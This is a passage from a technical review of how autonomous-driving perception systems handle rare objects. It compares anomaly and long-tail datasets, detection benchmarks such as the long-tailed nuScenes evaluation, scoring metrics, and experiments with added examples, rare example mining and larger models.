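Newer work still shows large differences between collections. Wizwand's *open set semantic segmentation* lists the method S2-Corr with an IoU of 82.9 percent on RoadAnomaly21, 74.6 percent on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes and only 36.3 percent on its real photographs. Someone who tested S2-Corr only on pasted objects would have expected much better results on real ones. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark can't be used to certify a system for the road, because no collection of this size comes close to covering every possible anomaly.

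### Simulation and machine-assisted selection

With simulation, researchers don't have to find or stage rare objects, and they can include events too dangerous to stage on a real road. *SDAC* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains simulated images from several cameras together with lidar data. Its anomalies are sorted into unusual objects, unusual scenes and unusual sequences of events, so that researchers can test each separately. Closed-set detectors did much worse on the anomalies than on normal scenes, and existing anomaly-detection methods were also unsatisfactory.

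A simulated test can only contain objects that someone has modelled. In *OpenAD*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes simulated objects less varied and less realistic than real ones. They instead chose 2,000 real scenes from five driving datasets and drew three-dimensional boxes around 6,597 corner-case objects. OpenAD also includes 13,164 common objects that the original annotators had already boxed, for a total of 19,761 objects in 206 classes.

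Xia and colleagues used a vision-language model to find scenes containing anything abnormal, and people then checked the selection. They avoided CODA's lidar-based approach because lidar alone can't pick out cables or nails close to the road surface. They report that language models have trouble identifying open manholes and fallen wires, so their filter probably missed some scenes with such objects. Unlike CODA's filter, which removed objects that a detector recognised, OpenAD's favours objects that a language model can detect, which may make the test easier for systems built on similar models.

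The scoring rules differ even more. CODA's main score ignores class names, but OpenAD requires a label close in meaning to the correct one, as measured by the image-text model CLIP. All the closed-set detectors trained on nuScenes had an average recall (AR) of 0.00 percent on unlisted classes in the nuScenes scenes, and less than 0.1 percent in scenes from the other datasets. The rule almost guarantees this result, because closed-set detectors have no names for these classes. They may still have put boxes around some of the objects.

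The best three-dimensional system, which combined a closed-set detector with an open-world one, reached an AP of 16.3 percent and an AR of 48.3 percent over all objects, two thirds of which are common. On unlisted classes alone, no system's AR exceeded 12.7 percent in nuScenes scenes or 17.0 percent elsewhere.

OpenAD can also show how detectors perform on familiar classes when only the place and sensors change. SparseBEV, a camera-based detector, had an AR of 61.4 percent on listed classes in nuScenes scenes but 7.1 percent in scenes from the other four datasets. Another detector, BEVFormer v2, fell from 56.6 to 27.2 percent. A collection recorded in new cities with new cameras can therefore produce very low scores even for classes that are common in the training data. Unless a test also includes common objects from the same scenes, a low score on rare objects is weak evidence that their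 rarity caused it.

### SearchAD: looking through every image

Filters miss an unknown number of objects. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having people inspect every image. The team, from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University, combined eleven existing datasets, including nuScenes, BDD100K, Cityscapes and Lost and Found, into a collection of 423,798 images. Annotators searched it for 90 classes that matter for driving, including wheelchairs, deer and temporarily invalid road markings.

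The work took eight months. Annotators spent an average of more than a minute on each image, or over 7,000 hours in total, and made at least two passes over each one.

The 344,966 training and validation images contain 513,265 boxes, or about 1.5 per image, so some of the 90 classes are not rare. The classes include traffic cones and rubbish bins. But each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of these images, or less than one in 1,380, and some appear in fewer than 50.

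Embacher and colleagues compared how often object classes appear in SearchAD, CODA and BDD100K. For each dataset, they counted the images containing each class per 100,000 images and ranked the classes by frequency. CODA's classes were about a tenth as frequent as the common classes in BDD100K, and SearchAD's were often ten times rarer still. Because CODA's scenes were selected, using them to estimate how often a car meets such objects would give a figure that is far too high.

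However, the factor of ten can't be used to correct the frequency of a particular object. The two datasets have different class lists, so the comparison doesn't show that dogs, for example, are ten times as frequent in CODA. The difference for a single class could be much larger. CODA kept about one in a thousand ONCE scenes, and if those included every scene with a dog, dogs would be about a thousand times as frequent in the selection as in the original recordings.

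SearchAD's object frequencies also differ somewhat from those of ordinary driving, because Embacher and colleagues inherited the choices of the eleven source teams, though they added no selection themselves. The nuScenes team looked for scenes with ambulances and animals, and the Lost and Found team placed its obstacles on the road.

### Why finding rare images limits training

SearchAD's benchmark tests retrieval, which means searching a large collection for images of a particular thing. Each query describes a class, such as people with sticks or crutches, in words or through five example images. The system ranks all the test images by how well they match. Most of the tested systems convert each image into a list of numbers in advance. A new search then takes seconds, because the system only has to convert the query in the same way and compare its list with those of the images.

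The metric is again mAP, here computed from ranked images and averaged over the 90 classes. If two images in the collection show a wheelbarrow and the system ranks them first and tenth, the precision is 1 at rank 1 and 2/10 at rank 10, and the AP is their mean, 0.6.

NARADIO, the best system not trained on SearchAD, reached an mAP of 14.27 percent with text queries. This is better than chance, since a random ranking would score close to zero on the rare classes. But for a class with ten relevant images, on average fewer than two appear in NARADIO's first ten results. Typical mistakes include returning road signs showing a cow in a search for cows, and mistaking a dirty windscreen for fog.

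Embacher and colleagues also fine-tuned BLIP2, another model that links images and text, on the SearchAD training images. Its mAP rose from 9.14 to 12.06 percent with text queries and from 7.95 to 11.13 percent with example images. Training on more examples of the rare classes evidently helps, even in a simple first attempt, but BLIP2 still scored below NARADIO.

Object size has a larger effect. BLIP2's mAP was 13.51 percent on the largest third of the objects and 1.45 percent on the smallest third. The model shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so an object 28 pixels wide in a photograph 2,000 pixels wide ends up about 3 pixels wide. Having BLIP2 process promising regions of each image separately raised its mAP with example images from 7.95 to 12.46 percent without fine-tuning. This was larger than the gain from fine-tuning on the same task, so scarce training examples can't be the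 only cause of the poor results.

These failures matter because developers can't label everything a fleet records. They can only train on the rare objects they find, and a search model is least likely to find the kinds of object it doesn't recognise. Strollers may therefore be scarce in the training data even if the fleet has passed hundreds of them, and driving more miles wouldn't necessarily add more to the training set.

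A developer doesn't need every example, though, so mAP may be too strict for this purpose. Among six queries examined more closely, NARADIO did best on open car boots, where 44 of its first 50 images were correct. That is enough to begin training, and the improved model can then search again. GroundingDINO, a detector that takes text prompts, is less practical because it needed more than 20 hours to search the test set, while BLIP2 took under six seconds.

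### Rarity defined by the driver's response

Two recent collections select scenes by what the driver has to do, because a rare object doesn't always require action. A driver need not react to a deer behind a fence but must react to an ordinary car that cuts in sharply.

For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) selected 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each from Waymo's driving records. The dataset is for end-to-end systems, which turn camera images directly into a driving path without a separate list of detected objects. Most of the selection rules describe an interaction with the car. For example, debris qualifies if it lies in the car's path and could cause damage, and an emergency vehicle qualifies if it blocks the road or the car has to pull over for it. Annotators marked the critical moment in each segment, when the event becomes visible and the car has to make a decision.

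People then rated three possible paths for the next five seconds on a scale from 0 to 10. They took off two points for each safety or legal violation or late reaction, and one for needless braking or inefficient driving. A system whose planned path stays close to a rated path gets that path's score, and the score falls quickly with distance, to a minimum of 4. The best published entry in 2025, Poutine, scored 7.986, and the weakest of the six that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored 7.543. Because the minimum is 4, these scores look better than they would on a scale starting at zero.

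*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly requires that an unusual object, road condition or event cause a meaningful change in the car's behaviour, such as braking, yielding or changing lanes. This is because the dataset is meant to train and test systems on driving decisions and the reasons for them, and a clip in which the car drives past a strange object without reacting contains no such decision. *CoLT-Drive* (2026) similarly groups rare objects by the action they require.

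The nuReasoning team had a language model rate the difficulty of clips from Motional, a self-driving company, on a scale from 1 to 10. Human experts reviewed the clips rated 5 or higher and accepted 82 percent of them. The resulting dataset has 20,000 clips from several American cities, each 20 seconds long. The main planning score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress, comfort and similarity to the recorded driver. The best model scored 73.1. It scored 65.0 without training on reasoning, and a version trained on a different driving dataset scored 52.6.

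Selecting clips by the recorded car's response removes many unusual but harmless objects, but it can also remove the worst perception failures. If the car drove over a plank without noticing it, the clip may not qualify because the car's behaviour didn't change. The scores also don't isolate perception, since a system can plan badly around an object it has recognised or avoid one by chance that it hasn't. Huang, Liu and colleagues note that their selection doesn't represent everyday driving.

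### From recall to failures per mile

Turning recall on a test set into a failure rate on the road also requires the natural prevalence of each kind of object. If a car meets objects of kind *i* in its path λᵢ times per mile and detects a share Rᵢ of them in time, the expected number of misses per mile is the sum of λᵢ(1 − Rᵢ) over all kinds. Multiplying this sum by the fleet's exposure, the miles it drives, gives the expected total number of misses.

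In an invented example, a curated set has 900 traffic cones and 100 dogs, and a detector finds 90 percent of the cones and 20 percent of the dogs, so its overall recall is 83 percent. The same detector could have a different overall recall in a city with many roadworks than in the countryside, because the mix of objects differs.

| Per million miles | City fleet | Rural fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Cones in the car's path | 10,000 | 500 |
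| Dogs in the car's path | 50 | 500 |
| Missed cones | 1,000 | 50 |
| Missed dogs | 40 | 400 |
| All misses | 1,040 | 450 |
| Misses estimated from the overall recall of 83 percent | 1,709 | 170 |

The same benchmark result corresponds to one miss every 960 miles in the city and one every 2,200 miles in the countryside. The overall recall is too high for the city fleet and too low for the countryside fleet, because neither meets cones and dogs in a nine-to-one ratio. Estimating the miss rate therefore requires the prevalence and recall of each kind of object, not just the total number of rare objects per mile. The number of misses also depends on the distance driven, and ten million city miles would produce about 10,400.

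Xu and colleagues provide one of the few measurements of prevalence. From records covering 6,391,012 miles, their automatic rules selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. People accepted about 30 percent of the selected material, which leaves roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.03 percent of the total.

Even this figure is a share of miles, not a count of events. The car would meet an event about every 310 miles if each lasted 20 seconds at 18 miles per hour, which is a tenth of a mile, but only about every 3,100 miles if each covered a whole mile. The figure also combines debris and animals with difficult junctions, cyclists and cars cutting in, so it doesn't show how common any one kind of object is.

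Recall also needs converting from a rate per image to a rate per encounter, because most of these test sets score each image separately, while a car takes many images of an obstacle as it approaches. If a detector misses an object in half of all images and the misses are independent, it misses the object in ten images in a row only about once in a thousand encounters. But a detector that has never learned to recognise a kind of object may miss it in all ten. A low recall can therefore mean either that the detector misses objects in some images or that it misses some objects in every image. The second is far more dangerous, although not every miss leads to a crash.

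Waymo's 0.03 percent counts only events that its selection process found. Most of the selection rules rely on labels from Waymo's own software, and people reviewed only what the rules selected, which left out 99.9 percent of the miles. An object the software missed would usually not have triggered a rule, so the true share of miles with such hazards could be higher.

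## Detection accuracy compared with how often a class appears in training

On the main benchmark for comparing accuracy with class frequency, detectors do worse on classes with fewer training examples, as expected if scarce training data causes perception failures. The lidar detector CenterPoint has a mean average precision (mAP) of 76.4 percent on the most common classes and 3.5 percent on the rarest. But most of this gap closes when researchers supply the correct class names, which suggests that the detector locates most rare objects but misclassifies them.

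### The Long-Tailed 3D Detection benchmark

The official nuScenes test merges many rare classes into larger ones or drops them. In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) instead retrained detectors on 18 nuScenes classes and scored each class separately. They grouped the classes by number of annotated boxes into many (over 50,000, five classes), medium (5,000 to 50,000, seven classes) and few (under 5,000, six classes). The most common class has 1,670 times as many boxes as the rarest. Cars outnumber ambulances by about 10,000 to 1 in the full dataset, but the 18-class benchmark combines ambulances with police cars.

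*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison, which now includes detectors from 2026. One of the strongest entries is from *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026). The table gives mAP in percent for each group of classes.

| Detector | Sensors | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
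| CMT | Lidar and cameras | 79.9 | 53.0 | 4.8 |
| CCF | Lidar and cameras | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 |
| FOMO-3D | Lidar and cameras | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |
| Late fusion (Ma and colleagues) | Lidar and cameras | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 |

The four systems with cameras score within one point of each other on the common classes, so a benchmark limited to those classes would hardly distinguish them. On the rare classes, the best of the four scores six times as high as the worst.

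FOMO-3D uses OWLv2, an image detector trained on over 10 billion pairs of images and text from the web. When Yang and colleagues replaced OWLv2 with a detector trained on driving images, in which the same classes are rare, FOMO-3D's score on the rare classes fell from 27.6 to 12.2 percent, while its score on common classes barely changed. This supports the idea that detectors do poorly on rare classes partly because they have few training examples, although the two image detectors also differ in design. FOMO-3D is too slow to run in a moving car, so Yang and colleagues suggest using it to label recordings.

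Late fusion combines two detectors that Ma and colleagues trained separately. CenterPoint predicts boxes from lidar data, and Co-DINO predicts boxes from camera images. The system projects each lidar box onto the image and looks for an overlapping image box. If the matched boxes have different classes, the system keeps the position from the lidar and the class from the image. It discards image boxes that match no lidar box and lowers the confidence of lidar boxes that match no image box.

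If the detectors agree on a class *c*, the system combines their confidence scores:

p(c | image, lidar) ∝ p(c | image) × p(c | lidar) / p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of the class before anyone looks at the object. Each detector's confidence already reflects how rare the class is, and dividing by p(c) avoids counting that rarity twice. Suppose 1 percent of pedestrians are children, and each detector gives a 30 percent probability that a particular pedestrian is a child. The formula gives 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.01 = 9 for "child" and 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.99 = 0.49 for "not a child", so the combined probability of "child" is 9/9.49, or 95 percent. The formula assumes that, for a given class, the two detectors' outputs are independent.

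Ma and colleagues chose the values of p(c) that gave the highest AP on validation data, rather than taking them from the actual class frequencies, and adjusted the confidence scores in the same way. Without these two steps, late fusion scores 23.5 percent on the rare classes, which is lower than FOMO-3D's score. The published results are for the nuScenes validation set, so if the tuning used the same scenes, late fusion's small lead over FOMO-3D may not hold on new ones.

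Udandarao and colleagues reported in 2024 that accuracy also rises with frequency outside driving. They found that the accuracy of web-trained image models on a concept increases roughly with the logarithm of how often the concept appears in the training data. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires multiplying the number of examples by roughly the same factor.

### Exceptions to the trend

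The scores of individual classes, again in percent, fit the trend less neatly than the group averages.

| Group | Class | CenterPoint | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Adult | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| Many | Car | 88.1 | 88.5 |
| Many | Traffic cone | 72.7 | 82.3 |
| Many | Barrier | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| Many | Truck | 62.7 | 68.1 |
| Medium | Motorcycle | 62.8 | 80.7 |
| Medium | Bus | 70.8 | 79.2 |
| Medium | Bicycle | 48.5 | 77.3 |
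| Medium | Construction worker | 22.2 | 63.9 |
| Medium | Pushable or pullable object | 32.7 | 57.2 |
| Medium | Trailer | 40.2 | 49.4 |
| Medium | Construction vehicle | 24.5 | 40.0 |
| Few | Stroller | 4.3 | 45.4 |
| Few | Personal mobility device | 0.1 | 42.3 |
| Few | Child | 0.1 | 32.1 |
| Few | Emergency vehicle | 10.3 | 28.0 |
| Few | Police officer | 1.8 | 16.1 |
| Few | Debris | 4.3 | 11.4 |

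With CenterPoint, every class with few examples scores lower than every class with a medium number. But trucks, with over 50,000 boxes, score lower than buses, which have fewer than 50,000. With late fusion, trucks also score lower than motorcycles and bicycles, and strollers now score higher than construction vehicles.

The "pushable or pullable" class has more than twice as many boxes as the bicycle class, but both systems detect bicycles much better. This is likely because pushable and pullable objects, which include shopping carts, luggage and rubbish bins, come in many shapes, while bicycles all look roughly alike.

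Strollers have about half as many boxes as children, but both systems score higher on strollers. The systems may be confusing children with adults. Ma and colleagues point out that a small child close to the camera can look like a tall adult far away. A stroller has a more distinctive shape, at least in a camera image.

Detection accuracy also depends on the detector's design. The original CenterPoint, which divides its classes into groups and gives each group its own output layers, reached an mAP of 31.2 percent on the 18 classes. Peri and colleagues replaced the separate layers with a single larger set shared by all classes, which raised the mAP to 39.2 percent with the same training data. Accuracy rose from 0.1 to 10.3 percent for emergency vehicles and from 60.1 to 72.7 percent for traffic cones, a common class. Some of the failures on rare classes were therefore due to a design that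 suited a shorter class list.

### Size, distance and lidar returns

Many rare objects are also small, and small objects produce few lidar points. Ma and colleagues write that even people struggle to find strollers in a lidar point cloud. A low detection score on strollers could therefore be due more to their size than to their rarity in the training data.

Ma and colleagues scored objects within 30 metres separately from those farther away. They also split each class in half by the number of lidar points on each object. The table shows CenterPoint's AP in percent.

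| Class | Near | Far | More lidar points | Fewer lidar points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.4 | 57.8 | 89.6 | 74.5 |
| Construction worker | 31.9 | 1.4 | 34.0 | 11.8 |
| Police officer | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Child | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Bicycle | 54.7 | 3.4 | 67.6 | 16.4 |

CenterPoint scores 57.8 percent on far adults and 1.2 percent on near children, so distance can't explain the gap between adults and children. The benchmark ignores pedestrians more than 40 metres away, so "far" covers only a narrow band of distances for them. Size can't be the whole explanation either, because police officers and construction workers are about as big as other adults, yet the detector scores much lower on them at the same distance.

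Within a class, accuracy falls sharply with distance. Accuracy on distant bicycles is about as low as on the rarest classes, although bicycles have over ten times as many bounding boxes as strollers. Late fusion also fails on most distant rare objects. Its AP for emergency vehicles is 43.1 percent nearby and 0.2 percent beyond 30 metres, where a car would ideally start to make way for an ambulance.

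A simpler explanation for the low scores on police officers is that a lidar scan shows the shape of a person but not the uniform. Adding cameras should help, and late fusion raises the AP on nearby construction workers from 31.9 to 65.6 percent and on nearby police officers from 0.3 to 18.7 percent. In an early version of late fusion, adding Co-DINO raised the average for the rare classes from 4.3 to 16.9 percent before Ma and colleagues used any extra driving images. But Co-DINO started from publicly released weights, so it had probably been trained on other photographs.

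A detector can do poorly on rare classes even when it has camera images as well as lidar data. CMT uses both, but it scores 88.6 percent on nearby adults and only 5.3 percent on nearby children. The images contain information that distinguishes children from adults, but CMT evidently didn't learn to use it from the available examples. Ma and colleagues suspect that transformer-based detectors such as CMT need more training data than the rare classes provide.

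Comparing the same kind of object in a dataset where it is common and one where it is rare also tests the effect of frequency. Yang and colleagues have a private dataset recorded mostly on American highways, where people and cyclists seldom appear. Their lidar-only detector scored 58.4 percent on people there, compared with CenterPoint's 86.3 percent on adults in nuScenes. The lower score is consistent with an effect of scarcity, but the highway test also includes people up to 230 metres away. The results for cyclists do not fit the pattern, because the detector scored 74.8 percent on them, slightly higher than its 73.5 percent on trailers and other towed objects. Some of the distance bands contained no cyclists, so those in the test may have been easier to see.

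### How rarity in the test lowers AP

A class that is rare in the training scenes is usually rare in the test scenes too. This lowers its average precision (AP) even if the detector recognises its objects as well as those of common classes, because the detector has more common objects to mistake for the rare class.

Suppose a detector draws a box around every pedestrian, labels 80 percent of children correctly and mistakes 2 percent of adults for children. In a test with 100 children and 100 adults, it labels 80 children and 2 adults "child", so its precision for that class is 98 percent. nuScenes has about 100 adults for every child. In a test with that ratio, 100 children and 10,000 adults, the same detector labels 80 children and 200 adults "child", and its precision falls to 29 percent. A detector that couldn't tell children from adults would have a precision of about 1 percent on that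 test.

A graph of AP against training frequency therefore exaggerates the effect of training. A detector can also have a low AP without missing any objects, as in this example, where it put a box around every child.

Peri and colleagues introduced hierarchical AP to show how much of the loss comes from confusion between related classes. It uses the nuScenes class tree, in which "child" and "adult" are siblings under "pedestrian", and "pedestrian" belongs to the general class "object". The score for children has three levels:

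- At level 0, which is ordinary AP, only a "child" box on a child is correct. Every other "child" box is a false alarm.
- At level 1, a "child" box on an adult or another sibling no longer counts as a false alarm. The test ignores it.
- At level 2, the test also ignores "child" boxes on cars, cones or any other labelled object.

In the example with 10,000 adults, scoring at level 1 would not count the 200 adults labelled "child" as false positives. Precision would rise from 29 to 100 percent, while recall would stay at 80 percent. In the FOMO-3D results, this kind of error matters for some classes and is negligible for others.

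| Class | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90.7 | 91.2 | 91.5 |
| Truck | 65.1 | 70.3 | 70.4 |
| Construction worker | 60.2 | 73.4 | 77.1 |
| Stroller | 40.1 | 54.8 | 58.2 |
| Child | 29.8 | 59.2 | 59.5 |
| Construction vehicle | 36.6 | 39.2 | 39.7 |
| Pushable or pullable object | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.6 |

The AP for children doubles when the test ignores "child" boxes on other pedestrians. The AP for pushable objects hardly rises, so other errors must keep it low, such as missed objects, objects detected as another class, or background detected as objects.

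Peri and colleagues justify hierarchical AP by arguing that labelling a child "adult" is better than missing the child. But they calculate the score for children from "child" boxes only, so a child with an "adult" box counts as missed at every level. CenterPoint's AP for children is 0.1 percent at all three levels, and it would be just as low if the detector had labelled every child "adult". Hierarchical AP can therefore show that a detector confuses two classes, but a low score doesn't show that it missed the objects.

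### Missing an object and misnaming it

In one experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced Co-DINO's output with the true image boxes and class names. CenterPoint still had to find each object in the lidar data, because late fusion discards image boxes that match no lidar box. The mAP on rare classes rose from 29.2 to 73.6 percent, compared with 73.9 percent on medium classes and 85.9 percent on common ones. The gap between common and rare classes shrank to about 12 points.

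AP can't be higher than recall, since a detector gets no credit for objects it never boxes. An mAP of 73.6 percent therefore means that CenterPoint boxed at least 73.6 percent of the objects, averaged over the six rare classes and the four distance thresholds. CenterPoint's own mAP on these classes was about 4 percent, even though most of the rare objects were already in its output, with the wrong class label or a low confidence score.

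CenterPoint outputs a very large number of boxes, and some of those the experiment recovered may have had confidence scores too low for a car's planner to use. The ground-truth image boxes also improved accuracy by showing which detections were false alarms on the background. The experiment therefore gives an upper limit on what better image recognition could achieve with these lidar boxes.

Ma and colleagues also counted the detector's wrong labels. It most often mislabelled rare types of vehicle as "car", rare types of pedestrian as "adult" and rare types of movable object as "barrier", which are the most common classes in those groups. This is a sensible guess when the sensor data are ambiguous, because a lidar shape that could equally well be a police officer or another adult is nearly always another adult.

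However, these counts probably include some missed objects. The test matches a prediction to any labelled object of a related class within two metres. If a detector misses a stroller but boxes the parent pushing it, the test can count the parent's box as a stroller misclassified as "adult". Ma and colleagues suggest that this matching also explains why bicycles sometimes appear to be mistaken for cars.

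CenterPoint's average recall of 95.5 percent for pedestrians of all kinds doesn't settle the matter either, because so few of them are children.

All of these results are for rare classes in the detector's label set. A detector that finds most strollers may still miss a dog if dogs are not in that set.

### When the wrong name matters to the planner

A car can still brake for a child misclassified as an adult or steer around debris misclassified as a barrier, because the bounding box gives the planner the object's position and size.

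An object's class matters more when the planner has to predict what the object will do. Wilson and colleagues describe forecasts of other road users' movements as the main input to planning, and note that buses and motorcycles behave differently. A child at the kerb is more likely than an adult to run into the road, so if the child is misclassified as an adult, the car may not slow down early enough.

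Some class labels also change what the car should do. A police officer may wave traffic through a red light, and drivers have to make way for an ambulance with its siren on. If the detector labels them "adult" and "car", the planner could avoid hitting either and still ignore the officer or block the ambulance.

Mistaking a child for an adult is more dangerous than the reverse because it can remove a safety margin, whereas mistaking an adult for a child usually just delays the vehicle slightly. When scoring children, level 1 of hierarchical AP does not penalize adults mistaken for children, but it gives no credit for children mistaken for adults. The improvement from 29.8 to 59.2 percent therefore mainly reflects the less dangerous error.

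Peri and colleagues didn't test how detection errors affect planning. They acknowledge that detecting the adult pushing a stroller might be enough for safe driving, but point out that a stroller can also be unattended. The benchmark treats attended and unattended strollers alike, although missing an unattended one is much more serious.

### Children, wheelchair users and the number of distinct examples

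Even the best system in the comparison has an AP of 32.1 percent on children, compared with 89.2 percent on adults. Its AP is 37.0 percent for nearby children and 1.5 percent for those beyond 30 metres. Scores also fall with distance on the "personal mobility" class, for which Yang and colleagues used the prompts "a scooter" and "a wheelchair". Late fusion scores 48.9 percent on nearby examples and zero on distant ones. Because the class combines different devices, its score doesn't measure how well the system detects wheelchair users in particular.

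Argoverse 2 has separate classes for wheelchairs, strollers, dogs and devices such as e-scooters. Wilson and colleagues trained a version of CenterPoint on the dataset and found that it performed poorly on these classes "despite significant amounts of training data". Each of the 26 classes they tested has at least 6,000 boxes. This seems to be strong evidence that scarcity is not the cause.

But many boxes can come from few objects, as with the ambulances in nuScenes. Argoverse 2 has ten labelled frames per second, so forty wheelchairs that each stayed in view for a whole 15-second scene would produce 6,000 boxes. The 1,072 stroller boxes in nuScenes could come from as few as 27 strollers. The true numbers of wheelchairs and strollers are probably higher, because most objects are in view for only part of a scene. Still, repeated pictures of one wheelchair are less useful for training a detector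 to recognize wheelchairs in general than the same number of pictures of different wheelchairs.

Ma and colleagues also tested CenterPoint on Argoverse 2, counting objects up to 50 metres away. It scored 30.2 percent mAP on the rarest group of classes, nearly nine times its score on the rarest group in nuScenes. Yet classes are more uneven in Argoverse 2, where the most common has 2,500 times as many boxes as the rarest. The ratio between common and rare classes therefore can't by itself determine accuracy on the rare ones.

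Ma and colleagues think the score is higher because the rare classes in Argoverse 2 have more examples. That is plausible, but part of the difference in box counts is because Argoverse 2 labels each object ten times per second and nuScenes twice. In Argoverse 2, 6,000 boxes cover 600 seconds of an object in view, and the stroller boxes in nuScenes cover nearly as much, at 536 seconds.

The two datasets differ in other ways that could affect the score. Argoverse 2 was recorded with two lidars instead of one, which puts more points on small objects. Its scenes come from six cities instead of two, so its examples may be more varied. The rare groups also contain different classes, and some may be easier to recognise. On the common classes, which have many training examples in both datasets, CenterPoint scores almost the same, with 77.4 percent on Argoverse 2 and 76.4 percent on nuScenes. This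 makes it less likely that one dataset is harder overall, but the second lidar could still make small objects easier to detect.

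## Experiments that add rare examples, larger models or synthetic scenes

Comparing classes can't show whether detectors fail because training data is scarce, since rare classes also tend to be small, varied in shape or easy to mistake for common ones. An experiment can instead change only the training and keep the test objects the same. If a detector then finds more strollers, their size can't explain the improvement. The experiments below show that new examples can fix a failure quickly, though mostly for the kind of object added, and that training on more ordinary driving can make a model worse at handling rare objects.

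### Repeating old examples and adding new ones

Reusing examples that developers already have takes the fewest resources. The 2019 method CBGS trains the detector more often on lidar scans that contain rare classes, and it pastes copies of rare objects from some scenes into others. According to Ma and colleagues, this works well for classes with a medium number of examples, such as bicycles and construction vehicles, but does not significantly improve detection of debris and strollers.

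This result helps to separate two kinds of scarcity. A detector may see strollers too seldom during training, or it may see too few different strollers. Showing it the same strollers more often would help if the first were the only problem, but copies add no new shapes. nuScenes may show only a few dozen different strollers, which a network can memorise without learning to recognise others.

New examples help. Ma and colleagues trained the image detector in their late-fusion system on extra labelled driving images, such as those in nuImages, a set of photographs from the nuScenes team, and left the lidar detector unchanged. The table shows mAP in percent. The last column repeats the finished system's scores with the true image boxes, a rough ceiling for gains from better image recognition.

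| Classes | Without extra images | With extra images | With true image boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many examples | 78.8 | 79.8 | 85.9 |
| Medium | 52.9 | 58.1 | 73.9 |
| Few | 16.9 | 23.5 | 73.6 |

The rare classes gained the most, 6.6 points, as one would expect if scarcity had been limiting their performance, but they also had the most room to improve. The extra images closed about 25 percent of the gap to the ceiling for medium classes, 14 percent for common ones and 12 percent for rare ones. The medium classes benefited most by this measure, as they did with CBGS. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rare examples, because the extra images added common objects too.

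Detection of some rare classes can improve without new data. Ma and colleagues trained CenterPoint to label each object at three levels, such as "child", "pedestrian" and "object", so that the network could apply what it learns from common classes to rare ones. AP on strollers rose from 4.3 to 8.7 percent, but AP on children stayed at 0.1 percent.

### Mining unusual vehicles

Class counts don't help find unusual objects within a class, such as an oddly shaped truck that carries the same label as every other vehicle. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) developed a way to estimate how unusual each object is and choose which ones people should label. They tested it on vehicles in the Waymo Open Dataset, treating a random 10 percent of the training recordings as labelled and hiding the labels of the rest. The procedure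 has six steps.

1. Train a lidar detector on the labelled recordings.
2. Run it on all the recordings. For each vehicle it boxes, take the network's internal activations inside the box and compress them into a short list of numbers, the feature vector.
3. Fit a density model to these vectors. It estimates how common vectors like a given one are.
4. Score each detection by its rarity, r = −log p(x), where p(x) is the estimated density at the feature vector x.
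5. Send the rarest detection to a person, who checks that the object exists and labels it in every frame where it appears. This labelled sequence is called a track. Delete all other detections that overlap the track, then move on to the next rarest, until the labelling budget runs out.
6. Let a program label everything else, give the human labels priority where the two overlap, and retrain the detector on the combined data.

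The density model in the third step is a normalizing flow, which learns a reversible function f that turns the feature vectors into values z = f(x) that follow a standard bell curve. The density of x is then the height of the bell curve at z, multiplied by how much f stretches the space around x. In one dimension, suppose f doubles every number. A vehicle with x = 0.5 has z = 1, where the curve's height is 0.242, so its density is 0.484 and its rarity is 0.7. A vehicle with x = 1.5 has z = 3, where the height is 0.0044, so its rarity is 4.7, and a person would label it first.

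Jiang and colleagues distinguish rare objects from hard ones. A detector's predictions may be uncertain for a flatbed trailer because it was trained on few of them, and more examples should help. Its predictions may also be uncertain for a car almost hidden behind a wall, but similar examples will not supply the missing lidar points. To exclude hard objects, the researchers built a second score from the disagreement among five detectors that differed only in their random starting weights, counting only objects within 50 metres that had more than 200 lidar points. Without these limits, 13.7 percent of the tracks with the highest disagreement were vehicles longer than 7 metres, the researchers' stand-in for rare vehicles. Applying the limits raised that share to 24.6 percent, compared with 30.6 percent for the density score and 2.6 percent for random selection.

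Each method in the main comparisons selected 1,268 tracks, about 3 percent of the unlabeled ones. With random selection, the retrained detector had an AP of 35.5 percent on large vehicles. With the density score, it had 48.3 percent. Selecting the tracks on which the detector was most wrong, which requires having the labels in advance, gave only 34.1 percent. Many of those tracks were probably hard rather than rare.

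The best version combined the density score with the filter for hard objects and used a stronger program to label the remaining tracks. Jiang and colleagues report a 30.97 percent improvement on rare objects, a relative gain from an AP of 43.6 percent with the same labelling program and no mined tracks to about 57.1 percent. Doubling the budget to 6 percent of the tracks made the detector perform as well as one trained on all the human labels, which scored 60.2 percent.

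This is good evidence that scarcity causes some of the failures on unusual vehicles, since the number of extra human labels stayed the same and only the choice of objects changed. But scarcity may not be the whole cause. Even the detector trained on every label scored 30 points lower on large vehicles than on ordinary ones, perhaps because large vehicles were still under 4 percent of the total, or because a long trailer is difficult to box when the lidar captures only one end. The method also ranks only objects that the detector has boxed, so it can't find a vehicle that the detector missed completely. Searching the images by description could find such a vehicle, because it doesn't depend on the detector's boxes.

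### Larger models

In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), mostly from Waymo, tested whether larger networks do better. They trained detectors with 25 million to 483 million parameters on up to 50 million ten-second driving segments, most of which an earlier detector had labelled.

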